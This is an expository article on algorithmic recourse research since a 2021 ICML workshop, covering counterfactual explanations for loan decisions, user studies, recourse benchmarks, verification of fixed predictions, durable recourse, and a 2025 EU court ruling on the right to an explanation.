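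How to evaluate recommendations properly was a pressing question in the workshop papers. ROAR and CARLA both counted a recommendation as successful when a model accepted the recommended profile. A real applicant would first have to reach that profile, so a recommendation to work 92 hours a week could count as successful without being usable.

The hour-long panel *From counterfactual reasoning to re-applying for a loan* (2021) brought together Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research, Ruth Byrne, Amit Dhurandhar and Alice Xiang. The organizers asked them to discuss what it would take to deploy recourse successfully in real systems, and encouraged the audience to ask questions.

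## What happened to recourse research after the workshop

Research on recourse kept growing after the workshop. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) noted in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* that there were more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations, many of them intended for recourse. But this growth alone is weak evidence of the workshop's influence, since its organizers already wrote in 2021 of a "recent surge of interest". Better evidence would be papers that began there, people who went on working together, or later studies that took up its questions.

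### Papers and people

Two of the papers with ten-minute talks were public well before July 2021. Von Kügelgen and colleagues had released their fairness paper in 2020 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju had posted ROAR, their method for robust recourse, in February 2021. The workshop gave both papers an audience. Valera's group had used workshops this way before, and the interventions paper appeared in the *Accepted Papers* of a 2020 ICML workshop months before its formal publication.

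The paper by König and colleagues is a better candidate for influence. They brought their idea of recourse that improves the real outcome to the workshop in 2021, and published a paper on "improvement-focused" recourse at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2023. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2025 paper, in which Kanamori and colleagues built on that idea. So researchers were still developing at least one idea from the workshop four years later, though König and colleagues might well have pursued it anyway.

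On July 29, 2023, organizers Valera, Karimi, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez also held another ICML workshop, in Hawaii and online, with four new co-organizers, including Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf had studied advice that still works after small changes in a person's circumstances. ICML's *Schedule* (2023) lists two familiar speakers, Lakkaraju on regulating explainable AI and Ruth Byrne on how people reason about counterfactual explanations of AI decisions.

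ICML's 2023 workshop *Could it have been different?* covered counterfactual reasoning in general. Its description mentions applications in personalized healthcare and AI safety, and Alison Gopnik of Berkeley spoke about play and causal inference in young children. None of the five contributed talks had "recourse" in its title. The organizers wrote that no venue had yet focused explicitly on methods involving counterfactuals, although four of them had run the recourse workshop two years earlier. They seem to have regarded the new event as different and broader. The home page doesn't mention the 2021 workshop or any repeat of it under the same name.

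### How people respond to advice

Valera and Markus Langer, a psychologist at the University of Freiburg, took up the workshop's question about people. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked volunteers to imagine wanting to buy a house and learning that AI systems at five banks had rejected their loan applications. After exclusions, 138 participants remained, 55% of whom had applied for a bank loan in real life.

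Every participant read five rejection letters in random order. One gave no explanation. Two gave a reason, either an insufficient bank balance or an insufficient monthly income. The last two gave advice on improving the applicant's chances next time, either by raising their income 10% or by asking for a loan 10% smaller. After each letter, participants rated on five-point scales how actionable the explanation was, how attractive the bank was, how fair the decision was, how well the bank had explained it ("informational justice"), and how just the procedure was. The table shows the differences in average ratings.

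| Comparison | Actionable | Attractive bank | Fair decision | Well explained | Just procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any explanation, compared with none | +1.71 | +0.87 | +1.05 | +1.42 | +0.71 |
| Advice, compared with a reason | +0.63 | +0.38 | +0.32 | +0.42 | +0.10 |
| Smaller loan, compared with higher income | +0.39 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit came from giving any explanation of the decision. Advice scored higher than a reason alone on every scale, but only slightly higher on how just the procedure seemed, and that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience with loans.

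They had expected the suggestion of a smaller loan to do best, since asking for less money is easier than earning more. Participants agreed that it was more actionable but found the bank less attractive, and the differences on the other three scales were too small to distinguish from chance. Langer and Valera's explanation is that people ask for a certain amount for a reason, and a bank that tells them to ask for less doesn't sound like a good place to borrow. Recourse algorithms that recommend smaller loans, as the causal method did for the man in the German credit data, usually count only the effort of making the reduction, not whether the smaller loan would still serve the applicant's purpose.

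The study has some weaknesses. The advice also revealed more about how the system worked, so participants may have liked it because they understood the decision better. A 10% raise and a 10% smaller loan may not be comparable changes. One letter mistakenly gave the bank balance, instead of the loan amount, as the reason for refusal, so the researchers could not test a fourth hypothesis. Because the refusals were imaginary, nobody had to follow the advice.

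Upadhyay and colleagues did measure what people do with an explanation. Their participants played career counselors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had between zero and five stars in four skills, and each course would add one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters. They earned a bonus if the student got the internship, and a larger one if the plan was faster. In the main experiment, with 100 participants after exclusions, the explanation was either a counterfactual, showing one set of skill levels that would have succeeded, or "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills.

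The researchers varied the course schedule, which the algorithm that produced the explanations had no information about. In half the tasks, a student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different choice of courses would have taken only two.

| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
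| Semesters needed when the schedule suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed when it did not | 2.90 | 2.47 |

Participants mostly followed the counterfactual even when doing so delayed the student by a semester. With reason codes, they looked for a faster route more often and succeeded about as often. Yet 74% preferred the counterfactual. This complicates Langer and Valera's result, because people may rate specific advice highly and still do worse by following it. Two further experiments tested ways to improve on reason codes. Adding the relative importance of each skill made no significant difference. Showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate, but plans still took longer than with reason codes when the advice didn't suit the schedule.

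The experiment shows that counterfactual advice can do worse, but not how often it would. The researchers designed the unfavorable schedules so that following the advice exactly would be slow, and the participants planned for fictional students rather than themselves. Still, real applicants often have circumstances that a lender's data leave out, such as childcare duties that rule out extra shifts.

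### Different people, different options

One response to this problem is to ask applicants what they can change before recommending anything. Valera, Langer and three others studied the effects of doing this in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). A person could rule out changing some features, or rank features by how hard they would be to change. The researchers then looked for the easiest causal intervention that respected those limits.

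The experiments used simulated loan data in which at most four features could change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. One method searched a grid of possible actions using the true causal equations, and accepted only realistic profiles, meaning those at least as likely in the data as the person's current one. The other, called iCARMA, used neural networks trained to produce recommendations quickly. It favored realistic profiles but did not require them.

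| Features each person could change | Grid search: success | iCARMA: success | iCARMA: realistic profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Fewer options meant either fewer successful recommendations or less realistic ones. iCARMA's success rate looks much better, but its recommendations often led to profiles that were unusual in the data. Rankings reduced success less than outright exclusions did, and the grid search still succeeded for 95.9% of people. But even when it took the rankings into account, it recommended a least-preferred change to between 39% and 49% of them, depending on how heavily it penalized such changes. If some of those people could not make the change, the success rate would be too high.

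Budde and colleagues also revisited fairness, but dropped the 2021 fairness paper's assumption that people in every group can take the same actions. In their case study, race had no effect on anyone's finances, but it influenced which two features a person could change. That alone made the cost and realism of recourse differ between racial groups. The researchers chose these limits themselves and call the setup stylized, so it shows a possible source of unfairness but doesn't measure a real one. They simulated people's preferences throughout the paper, and nobody yet knows how real applicants' limits are distributed.

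Some people have no workable recourse, a problem Ustun raised in the 2021 keynote. A lender can test for this by checking each person in its data, but it may miss later applicants with different profiles. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025), Lawless, Weng, Ustun and colleagues therefore checked whole regions of possible profiles, such as all applicants of a given age and gender.

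Their method, ReVer, relies on a result about linear inequalities called Farkas' lemma. For any table of coefficients *A* and list of limits *b*, exactly one of these statements is true:

$$\exists x:\ Ax \leq b \qquad\text{or}\qquad \exists y \geq 0:\ A^{\top}y = 0,\ b^{\top}y = -1$$

Here, the inequalities describe the people in a region, the actions open to them and the score needed for approval. A solution *x* is a person together with an action that would get them approved. If there is no solution, weighting the inequalities by the numbers in *y* and adding them up cancels every variable and leaves the contradiction 0 ≤ −1, which proves that nobody in the region has recourse. ReVer searches for the largest region with such a proof.

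On a data set of home-equity credit applications, the researchers compared ReVer with simpler checks in 155 regions. Checking only the people in the training data wrongly suggested that everyone in the region had recourse in 37.4% of regions. Checking 100 random profiles reduced this to 12.3%, and on two other data sets the random check never made this mistake. Some of the profiles the checks missed may not match any real person, since a region includes every combination of features that the rules allow. ReVer took under five seconds on average.

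Lawless and colleagues also audited Pennsylvania's risk assessment tool for criminal sentencing. They found two groups, defined by age and gender, whose members the tool could never class as low-risk, whatever their criminal history. ReVer works only for linear models, and it can't determine whether such a rule is acceptable. It also depends on someone correctly specifying what people can change.

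### Advice that has to last

ROAR protected applicants against changes to the model, but advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Suppose two places are available and the last successful applicant scored 0.51. The rejected applicants learn that they need 0.51, and two of them reach it. If a stronger newcomer also applies, only one of those two can get a place.

Ceccon and colleagues simulated this kind of competition over many rounds. Some rejected applicants gave up, some managed only part of the recommended change, and some waited before reapplying. The usual advice, to reach the most recent cut-off, was unreliable. Only about 40% of those who followed it fully and reapplied succeeded.

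The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One program chose a target score that would stay high enough for a set number of rounds. Another chose how each applicant should reach it, favoring features that were easier to change. This gave a better balance between reliable and achievable advice than the alternatives they tested. But more reliable advice was harder to follow, and fewer people managed to follow advice that had to last for five rounds instead of one.

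The simulation treated features as causally independent, so it left out the causal relationships between features that are central to Valera's work. Applicants could also receive poor recommendations while the program was still learning from them.

Comparing all these methods remains hard. That work began with CARLA in 2021, and Karimi, now at the University of Waterloo, took it up with four colleagues in *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026). The paper put 27 methods into one framework and tested them on four data sets and four types of model, in about 200 compatible combinations. Each test used at most 50 people with unfavorable predictions.

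They also checked whether the methods reproduced their published results. For ROAR, 36 of 72 measurements came within 15% of the original figures. The success rates generally agreed, but the costs often didn't. In a new test, they generated advice for a neural network trained on German credit records and checked it on a model trained on a corrected version of the data. ROAR's success rate fell from 90% to 68%. On criminal records, following ROAR's advice meant changing all seven features the model used, which makes its robust advice less useful.

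No method was best overall. One called LARR had a perfect success rate in the German credit test before and after the change, but found no successful recommendation for a neural network on the criminal records. Ahmed and colleagues mostly used each method's published settings, so careful tuning might change results like these. Like CARLA, their benchmark leaves out causal methods, so it doesn't compare Valera's approach with its competitors. They plan to add causal methods later.

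### Law and practice

EU law now gives some people a right to an explanation, though not necessarily to recourse. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the customer requested "meaningful information" about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet withheld some of it as a trade secret, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts.

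The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case on February 27, 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), states that the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made that allows them to understand and challenge it. This goes against the 2017 argument of Wachter and colleagues that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation. According to a legal summary by Data Protection Hub, a company must explain the procedure and principles it used but need not disclose the algorithm. If trade secrets prevent an explanation, the matter can go to closed proceedings.

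The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it may not apply when a loan officer weighs a model's score against other evidence. A counterfactual explanation could help a lender meet the court's standard, but an applicant can understand and challenge a refusal without a plan for reversing it.

Evidence of recourse in actual use is much weaker. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that versions of reason codes are already common in credit scoring. But a list of reasons doesn't tell an applicant how much to change. None of the experiments and simulations described above followed real applicants who received a lender's recommendations, acted on them and applied again. Langer and Valera warn that someone who follows a bank's advice and is still refused may react especially badly.
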